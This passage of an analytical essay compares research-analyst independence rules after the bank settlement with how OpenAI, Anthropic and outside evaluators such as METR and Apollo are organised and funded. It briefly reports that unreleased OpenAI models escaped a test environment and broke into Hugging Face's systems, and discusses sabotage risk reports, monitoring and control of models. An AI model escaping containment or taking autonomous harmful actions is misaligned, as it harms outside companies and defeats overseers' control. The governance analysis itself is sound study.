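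But Lys and Sunder (2008), in *Endogenous Entry/Exit as an Alternative Explanation for the Disciplining Role*, argued that the independents' decisions about which companies to cover explained the result better. For example, if independents tend to start covering a company when it becomes easier to forecast, everyone's forecasts will improve at about the same time, even if no analyst restrains another. The settlement's requirement avoids part of this problem, because the consultants had to seek outside research on every stock a bank covered, whether or not a provider would have chosen to cover it.

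An outside analyst also adds less if they copy the bank. *Independent and Affiliated Analysts*, a theoretical paper, finds that an independent analyst both restrains an affiliated analyst before that analyst issues a rating and follows the rating afterwards. Two matching ratings on a customer's statement could therefore mean that the bank's analyst had been careful, or that the outside analyst had followed the bank.

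Restraint could explain the fall in affiliation bias that Larocque and her co-authors found at the twelve banks, since only those banks had to show customers a second opinion. But the penalties and the stricter separation could also explain it, and some of the banks had changed their ratings policies. By 2005, Goldman required its analysts to rate at least 10% of their stocks as likely to underperform and no more than 25% as likely to outperform. Clarke, Khorana, Patel and Rau (2006), cited by Hovakimian and Saenyasiri, found that the settlement had no effect on the relative bias in analysts' forecasts. That is only weak evidence against restraint, because banking clients' influence had been easier to see in ratings than in forecasts.

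Customers' trading records could help show whether customers lacked interest in the outside research or it was poorly delivered. If customers whose brokers had told them about a lower outside rating bought as many shares as those who heard only the bank's "buy", they probably didn't care about the second opinion. If they bought fewer, while customers who had only received the rating on a statement ignored it, the problem was how the research was delivered.

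The end of the requirement in July 2009 offers a way to test whether outside research had restrained the banks' analysts. Merrill and Morgan Stanley planned to keep providing it when other banks could stop, and the court did not relax the separation rules until the following March. If outside research had been a restraint, affiliation bias should have risen at the banks that stopped, compared with the two that continued. The comparison would be imperfect, because those two banks chose to continue and may have differed from the others in other ways. It would also need several years of ratings after 2009.

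## Separation inside AI companies

The sanctioned banks needed a court's permission to change the rules that protected their analysts, but AI companies write the rules for their own safety staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies on who assesses a model's risks and who decides whether to release it. The chief executive has a large part in the final release decision at both companies, and neither policy separates assessors from the people who build the models.

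### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Before OpenAI releases a frontier model, its staff test whether the model has reached a threshold for dangerous abilities. Under the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also gets a report on the planned safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards.

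The group can't stop a release, because the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The chief executive also appoints its members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so a member who opposes a launch may need reappointment by the executive who wanted it. OpenAI did not name the members in the framework, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out.

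OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and oversees safety across all of OpenAI, including the company that sells the models. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Paul Christiano, who previously worked on AI standards for the US government, has joined the committee and will attend meetings of the company's own board without a vote.

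This makes the committee somewhat independent of the business. But the framework doesn't require the committee to approve each release, so a model goes on sale unless the committee notices a problem and acts in time.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements. The framework does not change who makes release decisions, but the company must now write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would undermine that reasoning. Reviewers can at least compare that reasoning with what happens later.

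Two months later, OpenAI's chief research officer told staff that safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice-president of research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The settlement let the heads of research and investment banking share a boss only if that boss had no direct responsibility for banking. If building models is the equivalent of banking, the settlement would have ruled out Glaese's job. OpenAI's researchers don't sell anything themselves, but they have spent months on a model and presumably want to see it released.

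### Anthropic's executives and its trust

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's own experts assess the risks, draft the report, and collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then share the report, the internal comments and their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

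The board and the trust must approve a report only if "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already make the world dangerous, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. A second approval makes sense here because, in a close race, the same argument could justify almost any release. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two people who would need this approval and also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the officer may decide whether the approval is needed.

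Competition has also changed the standard that assessors apply. Anthropic had committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks and to explain why the benefits justify them.

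GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic can use the reports to signal that it considers the industry's risks unacceptably high even if it goes ahead. This could make assessors' findings more honest, because executives have less reason to fight a finding of high risk if it doesn't automatically block a sale. But such a finding is also less useful for restraining the company.

Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review of the reports, and it must approve the reviewers the company chooses (Anthropic, 2026). Regulators had a similar veto over the banks' monitors, but those regulators were independent of the banks, whereas the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

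### How the two companies compare with the settlement

| The settlement's rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts never report to bankers | Safety teams report to a vice-president of research and safety | Policy doesn't specify whom the experts report to |
| A committee without bankers reviews changes of rating | Advisory group reviews each assessment; chief executive or designee appoints it | Colleagues comment on drafts; no fixed committee |
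| Senior managers set the research budget without bankers, and a board-level committee checks | Chief executive or designee provides the resources | Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether resources are sufficient |
| Bankers have no input into analysts' pay | No rule on pay in its decision-making procedures | No rule on pay in its policy |
| Bankers and analysts talk about work only in listed cases | No such limit | No such limit; at least 200 employees get the full report |
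| An outside monitor checks compliance once | Outside evaluators began working on site in November 2026 | An outside firm checks procedures about once a year |

The budget matters more than it did for analysts, because safety work uses the same scarce computing power as the company's products. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new system for monitoring models during training and testing needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. An executive under pressure to launch could cut that share without giving an order to any assessor. Neither company's policy includes a yearly check like the one the banks' audit committees carried out.

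Anthropic's annual outside check has the same limit as the banks' monitors. It covers whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Anthropic staff can also report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, and the company promises to protect the people who make them. Bank staff had a broader duty to report any attempt to influence research for the sake of banking business. An Anthropic executive who argued for milder wording might not breach the policy, since it invites comments and gives the chief executive a deciding vote.

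### Safety staff who hold shares

AI companies usually pay their employees, including safety staff, partly in shares, so the assessors own part of the company whose product they assess. For stock analysts, the industry-wide rules restricted trading in the companies they covered.

Anthropic's policy bars people from externally reviewing a Risk Report if they, or anyone above them in their own organisation, have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy has no such rule for the employees who draft the report or the two people who approve it, and an employee with shares would not meet the standard for external reviewers.

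Safety assessors who own shares in their employer can have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, the Associated Press reported. At that price, an assessor who owned 20,000 shares would hold $1.66 million in stock. If the assessor's finding delayed a model and the share price fell by 5%, the assessor would lose $83,000.

Shareholding can give an assessor a financial reason to release a dangerous model, even though, as its defenders can reply, a disaster would hurt the assessor too. Suppose release would leave the assessor $83,000 better off, but a serious incident would halve the share price and cost the assessor $830,000. An assessor who thought only about money would want to release the model whenever the chance of an incident was below 10%, because the expected loss would be less than $83,000. The assessor can't lose more than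 the value of the shares, however much harm the model does to everyone else. Even if an incident would make the shares worthless, the break-even chance would be 5%, which is far too high for a model that might help to kill large numbers of people.

Most assessors presumably care about more than their shares, and some took the job because they worry about these risks, so they are unlikely to make a crude calculation like this one. But owning shares could still make the reassuring interpretation of ambiguous evidence seem a little more convincing to them.

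A ban on bonuses for launching a model would not solve the problem if pay could still depend on the company's overall results. The settlement allowed this for analysts. It did limited damage at a large bank, because the fee from a $200 million share offering raised total revenue by less than 0.3%. An AI company, however, may depend on a few models. Suppose a new model would bring in 30% of the company's revenue over a year, spread evenly, and a safety finding delays it by two months. Unless customers buy an older model instead, the company loses 5% of its annual revenue. If safety staff's bonuses are a fixed share of revenue, they also fall by 5%, about 19 times the effect of losing the bank's deal.

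Shares create even more pressure than a bonus of this kind, since their price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. They also make dismissal more expensive for the assessor, because companies commonly hand over promised shares in stages and employees who leave lose the rest. If half of the assessor's 20,000 shares were still to come, losing the job would cost $830,000 at the offer price. Someone with the power to dismiss assessors could therefore put a lot of pressure on them without mentioning pay.

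The practical case for giving safety staff shares is that a company needs good people to do this work. Banks lost star analysts after they stopped paying them for deals, and an AI company that denied shares only to its safety staff might likewise lose its best assessors to its own product teams or a rival. Those who stayed might have less influence with much richer colleagues.

Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would meet part of this objection, and it is easier once a company's shares have a public price. But cash would not offer the chance of a large gain, which helps draw people to a fast-growing company. Existing staff would also keep the shares they had already received. Selling those shares on a fixed schedule would prevent staff from timing sales around an assessment, but the conflict of interest would remain until they had sold them all.

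### Dissolved teams and paused training

Regulators could prove pressure at Merrill and Salomon with e-mails in which bankers and analysts discussed ratings and fees. The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic is mostly about reorganisations and missed steps, and it doesn't show that anyone changed a finding to help a sale.

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on making AI systems follow their intended objectives, less than a year after creating it. According to Carrier Management (2024), the company moved some members to other groups, and the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. By the end of the month OpenAI had set up the Safety and Security Committee, which was first asked to review the company's safety practices. Disbanding the team may show how OpenAI ranked long-term safety research against other work, but it is weak evidence of commercial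 pressure on any particular model's safety assessment.

The changes at OpenAI in July 2026 affected the assessors more directly. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was responsible for the company's tests of dangerous capabilities, and he left after it merged safety and research. According to Stan, the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

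In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Next Web had published an article based on the *Financial Times* report without first asking OpenAI for comment, and later said it should have asked. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

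In both accounts, OpenAI had made senior staff responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that they all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The dispute is partly about whether this still counts as a team, but for independence it matters more whether someone below the chief executive sees all the risks together and can object to a release. According to OpenAI, Jain could do both, while Constantin wrote that no single team had the whole picture any longer. The original article also linked the reorganisation to streamlining before a planned public share offering. That would be a commercial motive, but it isn't evidence that an assessment changed.

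Anthropic has disclosed some lapses. In 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and said the extra time had improved them. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well produce better tests, and nothing suggests that Anthropic made the change to help sales. But Anthropic judged its own lapse and then relaxed the rule it had broken, which a bank bound by an undertaking could not have done.

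There is also evidence that safety concerns can slow a company down. In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra. The company said the cost and delay to its research were great.

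The pause shows that OpenAI's leaders will accept a delay in some circumstances. It is weaker evidence about whether their assessors are independent, because the leaders acted after a break-in at another company, with the press and the public watching. An assessor's independence matters most when the only warning is an ambiguous test result that nobody outside the company has seen.

OpenAI is also rewriting the framework. It began the work as its models approached or reached the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new rules may be stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. If OpenAI adopts this, assessors would have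 a say earlier, when the company has spent less on the model and has less to lose by changing it. However, OpenAI has an obvious interest in where it sets the new thresholds, because its models are approaching or have reached the old ones.

### Review by a second team

In 2025 Anthropic had one group of its researchers check another group's assessment. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. They focused on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they began, and judged the risk to be very low but not negligible.

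Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote one review of the report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote another. The reviewers saw evidence not included in the report, and the authors revised their work over several rounds. Both reviews accepted the overall conclusion but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. The authors agreed with most of the criticism and published the report before settling every disagreement.

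Anthropic published the reviews alongside the report, so readers could see where the second team had doubts. The banks' oversight committees worked in private, and their monitors' reports stayed secret. A reviewer named in a public document risks their reputation if the assessment later looks careless.

A second team is well placed to find weak tests. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. One was best-of-N, in which testers let the model try a task several times and keep its best attempt. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, a tester who lets it try once will usually see it fail, but over ten independent attempts it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A reviewer who asks how many attempts the testers allowed can find this error without new evidence.

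Reviewers who work for the same company as the authors are less likely to correct a bias they share. Both groups probably own shares in the company, and both answer to the same chief executive. They may also rely on the same tests, so if nobody has looked for a particular danger, both can honestly report that they found no sign of it. METR's review avoided the shared financial interest and chief executive, but outside reviewers depend on the company for access.

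Timing also limited the 2025 review. The report covered models that Anthropic had already released, so even a damning review could not have delayed their launch. The authors acknowledged that it was a trial run for future assessments.

Since then, the judgements have become harder to check. In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company had decided that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. Like a stock rating, a judgement that a model's risk is low is hard to prove wrong, because a year can pass without a disaster even when the risk was far too high.

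The later Risk Reports make internal comments a routine step. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the comments with the draft, and the board and the trust receive them afterwards. Executives therefore can't easily hide an objection from the directors. But the policy doesn't require a named second team or a written answer to that team's criticisms, and the directors usually see the objections only after the executives have decided.

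Reviews by the banks' oversight committees seem to have done little to reduce optimism, even though the committees excluded bankers. Anthropic's policy doesn't exclude anyone from commenting on a draft.

### The case against a strict firewall

AI safety staff can often get a weakness fixed, whereas a stock analyst who finds one in a company can only write about it. Lessons that Bowman and his colleagues drew from the sabotage report and its reviews supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. The changes were intended to make the models' written reasoning more accurate and easier to monitor. The report might have had less effect if a firewall had kept the researchers from discussing their concerns with the people who train the models.

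Some safety work is also too urgent to wait for a lawyer to chaperone each conversation. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Assessors who work beside developers also learn things that formal tests miss. They hear when a model starts to behave oddly, and they know which techniques bring out its full abilities. An assessor who sees only a finished model and a list of approved questions may underestimate what it can do, which would be a serious mistake even if the assessor had no conflict of interest.

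The drawback is that people who help to build a product also judge their own work. Heidecke's job at OpenAI covered both training models to behave well and testing whether they were dangerous. When the same team designs and assesses a safeguard, a poor result delays the launch and reflects badly on the team. Close colleagues may also not want to disappoint each other, and the slow change among the sanctioned banks' older analysts suggests that such loyalties can continue after the contact ends.

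A company could get many of the benefits of both integrating and separating its safety staff by separating only the final judgement. Safety staff would work with developers to find and fix problems, and a smaller group that had not built the safeguards would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. That group would need to question the developers freely, but it could keep a record of those conversations. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already has a similar role. To make it independent, OpenAI would have to let someone other than the chief executive appoint its members and give its objections more force than recommendations.

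## Who pays outside evaluators

An AI company's chief executive can't cut an outside evaluator's bonuses or abolish its team, but someone still has to pay for the work. AI developers describe a model's abilities and risks in documents called system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 of these cards to the organisations that carried them out and to those organisations' funders.

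Developers carried out 68% of the evaluations themselves, and outsiders carried out the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and some took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Most of the funding came from a small set of charities, companies and governments, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

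The study could only map what evaluators and funders had disclosed, so it may have missed some payments from developers. A count also gives a quick test the same weight as a month-long investigation, and it leaves out any outside work that developers didn't cite. The figures show how few outside evaluators there are and who supports them, but not whether the money changed anyone's findings.

### Four sources of money

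Funders have power over an evaluator mainly because they can stop paying. The four main ways of paying give that power to different people.

| Source of money | Who can cut it off | What that gives them power over |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the assessed company | The company, by hiring someone else next time | The evaluator's income from repeat business, and so possibly the tone of its reports |
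| Donations | Each donor | How many people the evaluator can hire and which risks it can afford to study |
| A pooled levy on AI companies | A company that leaves, if membership is voluntary; the fund's managers, by choosing another evaluator | The size of the fund; each evaluator's share of the work |
| Public money | Ministers, legislators or the agency in charge | Which risks the evaluator studies and whether the programme survives a change of government |

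Fees are the easiest funding to arrange, because the company that needs an assessment buys one. Laws may make fees more common. SB 315, an Illinois law described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), requires large frontier developers to retain an outside auditor every year, and a developer that retains its own auditor will normally pay for the audit.

Public funding removes the company's power over the evaluator's budget but exposes the evaluator to politics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House favoured letting the AI industry find ways to police itself. An evaluator that depended on US government funding would have had reason to worry about its future, whatever its evaluations found.

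### METR and Apollo Research

Two of the best-known outside evaluators have nearly opposite funding policies. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Most of its money comes from donations by foundations and individuals. It also receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

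METR considers independent funding crucial for being free to choose the most promising research, and one way to keep that research accurate and unbiased. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that part of METR's job is to judge developers' arguments that their own models are safe.

The policy used to be looser. In the same post, Barnes wrote that METR would take donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and these donations made up less than half of its funding. An evaluator that got 40% of its income from the staff of a few companies would have found it hard to call itself independent of them, even if no company paid it directly.

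METR still accepts what it describes as significant free use of the companies' models, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives, because several companies gave it even when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them. In October 2026 Anthropic also supplied six METR employees with workspace and equipment in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

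If a developer stopped giving METR free use of a publicly available model, donors could pay for it instead. But they couldn't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused. Refusing fees therefore removes one way a company can influence an evaluator, but the company still controls access.

Apollo Research, which studies catastrophic risks from AI systems, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out work in which the fee depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Apollo also removes staff with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

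Apollo argues that evaluators should be paid fairly and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. It presents fees as right for now but leaves room for other mechanisms once the field has matured. Fees also increase with the workload. If developers release twice as many models, an evaluator that charges for each assessment can hire more people, while one that relies on gifts has to persuade its donors to give more.

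A market price is meant to stop a company from buying goodwill by overpaying, though that price is hard to determine with so few sellers. The ban on outcome-dependent fees stops a company from paying more for a mild report. Neither rule addresses an evaluator's incentive to please a company in order to win its next contract.

Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year, including $3 million from one developer. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client from 10% to 50%, issuing it would cost the evaluator an expected $1.2 million a year, or 12% of its income, even if the developer paid the full fee for the report. With ten clients paying equal fees, the expected loss would be only 4% of income. But few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that specialises in them can't spread its risk across many clients.

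The case against METR's approach is that donations might not pay for enough work. Barnes wrote that METR's main constraint was hiring, which was limited by fundraising because AI companies offered the same people such high pay. That problem has since eased. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors. By August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. A smaller evaluator without METR's reputation might struggle to do the same.

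In October 2026, METR criticised a risk report from Anthropic, which gives it free access. METR agreed with the report's main conclusion, that the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". One critical review doesn't show that METR is unbiased, just as Blodget's correct calls on GoTo didn't show that he was.

A better test would compare paid and unpaid evaluators across many models, the way researchers compared affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. OpenAI may have created an opportunity for this in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). But the comparison only works if both kinds of evaluator judge the same risk in the same model, often enough for a pattern to appear.

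### Donors who invested in AI companies

A donor may also own part of the company that the evaluator is assessing. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that this is common. He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators calling themselves independent. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity stood between them and their inspectors.

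Public records support part of this. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, of $124 million. It named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as another investor. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that Schmidt co-founded, and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps direct Tallinn's giving.

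So two men who invested in Anthropic have also helped pay for METR, which assesses Anthropic's models. These records don't show how many shares either man held when the gifts were made, or that either tried to influence METR's work. METR names its donors but doesn't say how much each gave, which makes it hard to judge how badly losing one would hurt it.

A donor's financial interest in a developer can be large compared with its gift to an evaluator. Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $5 million a year and owns $500 million of shares in a developer. A report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the donor as much as the year's donation. This could put pressure on the evaluator even if the donor never complained, because the evaluator's managers could do the same calculation when planning next year's budget.

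Still, the pressure is weaker than when the developer pays the evaluator. A developer decides whether to hire the same evaluator again and has an obvious reason to care about each report. A donor who holds a small stake in one developer may care much more about the evaluator's general purpose than about any one report. METR also has many donors, so it could probably survive losing one more easily than a firm with three clients could survive losing a client.

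Donors may also push evaluators the other way, towards alarming findings. Many funders of work on AI risk belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats the dangers of advanced AI as one of its main causes. A donor who believes AI could destroy humanity might prefer alarming findings regardless of their effect on the share price. Some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies, Curi reported, while other critics object to their ties to effective altruism. A donor who owned AI shares and also feared AI might push evaluators in both directions, and outsiders would not know which pressure was stronger.

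Rules about money also don't cover personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that the appointment came after the investigation ended. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes that disclosure and argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside.

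AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating their models. Former developers may notice things that an evaluator who has never built a frontier model would miss, but they will still have ties to their old colleagues even if someone else funds their work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

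The strongest evidence on how payment affects assessors comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of another arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

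They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one, plants went on hiring their own auditors. In the other, of 233 plants, three things changed at the start:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid each auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements.

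In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements found that about 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

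The researchers assigned plants to the new system at random, which makes this much stronger evidence than any comparison of banks before and after the settlement. But the plants, like the twelve banks, got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The auditors had no client to please, many earned higher fees than before, and they knew that someone might check their work. If the researchers had changed only the source of the money, auditors could still have invented readings without visiting the plants.

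A change in who paid for credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's started charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

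When the source of Standard & Poor's money changed in 1974, the change came without spot checks or random assignment. But this wasn't an experiment, and something else about the agency could have changed that year. The agency also had a great many clients, so it didn't come under any single client's control. An AI evaluator with three or four clients has more to lose from offending one.

### A pooled fund for AI

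*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an arrangement that resembles part of the Gujarat experiment. Leading AI companies would each pay a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and set the standards assessors must meet. After a fixed period, assessors would have to switch to assessing a different company.

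Koivula and Tlaie suggested a rate of 0.05% of spending, or about $10 million to $50 million each for companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion. They compared these sums with the average auditing fees of large US companies. They also called philanthropy unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. METR has since raised more than $50 million in six months, which weakens the objection about size, at least for METR. Those commitments may have to last several years, though.

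The pool would break the link between an assessor's report on a company and its next contract with that company. But the companies might still all prefer a fund whose assessors are quick and not too demanding, and if contributions are voluntary, they could threaten to leave together. The settlement's pay rules had a similar gap, because analysts' bonuses could still reflect the bank's overall profits.

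A legal duty to contribute would solve the problem of companies leaving. Koivula and Tlaie instead wanted the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund with money from its founding members. This would be faster than legislation but would give those companies a lot of influence over the fund's first rules and managers.

The plan also includes less checking than the Gujarat experiment. Koivula and Tlaie call for a second person to check each piece of work and for a protected channel for assessors to report interference. They don't propose that a separate team repeat a random sample of assessments. Without these repeat assessments, the fund's managers would have trouble telling a careful assessor from one who found nothing because they hardly looked. The research that banks had to buy under the settlement is a warning, because its quality fell once providers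 could no longer expect further contracts.

Some AI tests would be fairly easy to repeat. A second team could run the same set of hacking tasks on the same model and compare the scores. A broad judgement that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe would be harder to check this way, because there is no single quantity to measure again.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would both fund and accredit evaluators. Accreditation would give it a second way to discipline evaluators, since it could withdraw approval from those who do poor work, but would also concentrate a lot of power in one place. An evaluator that fell out with the clearinghouse might have nowhere else to go, whereas one that loses a donor can look for another.

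### Conflict rules for evaluators

Evaluators need rules for the conflicts of interest that remain no matter who pays them. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the nonprofit evaluator founded and chairs the forum, a network of twelve organisations.

To meet the standard, an evaluator must not be under the organisational or financial control of the company whose system it assesses. It must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares a competitor of that company holds in the evaluator. The checklist includes a question on whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

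The rule on control excludes the most obvious cases, such as a developer setting up its own evaluator and calling it independent. But a client can influence an evaluator without controlling it. If one client supplies 60% of an evaluator's fees, the staff may be anxious not to lose it, even if it owns no shares and appoints no directors.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that the question about employment covers only current jobs, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or is about to join it, can truthfully answer no. He reports that one METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on an assessment of the company in November 2026, and METR answered no to the question. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about past ties too. *PNAS*, which he cites, counts any from the previous four years.

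His evidence for this case comes from METR's own disclosures, so METR had not hidden the talks. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, which a careful evaluator would read as covering a job offer. The specific question matters most for an evaluator who is careless or would prefer not to mention an offer. Adding "in the past four years, or under discussion" would be a small change.

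Disclosure alone wouldn't remove the problem. An evaluator hoping for a job that pays several times as much has a stronger personal incentive than any their employer faces. Readers who know about the job talks can discount the report, but they can't work out what the evaluator would have found without them. The evaluator would have to step aside for the assessment to be free of that influence.

METR's policy has a broader test. Staff write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether, if METR published them, "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment. The test covers friendships and job offers that no checklist anticipated. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to judge how a reasonable outsider would react, and Bak-Coleman thinks such a person would already have lost some trust because of METR's donors.

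The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant commercial business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. The conditions would allow an ordinary fee like Apollo's.

The limit on other business addresses the kind of conflict of interest seen at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. If an AI evaluator charged a developer $500,000 for an assessment and also sold it a $5 million monitoring system, the evaluator could lose the larger contract by writing a harsh report.

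Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its four outside assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investor with a minority stake may have none. If the stake did create a bias, it might well be towards harshness, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and a reader who checked only for leniency would miss it.

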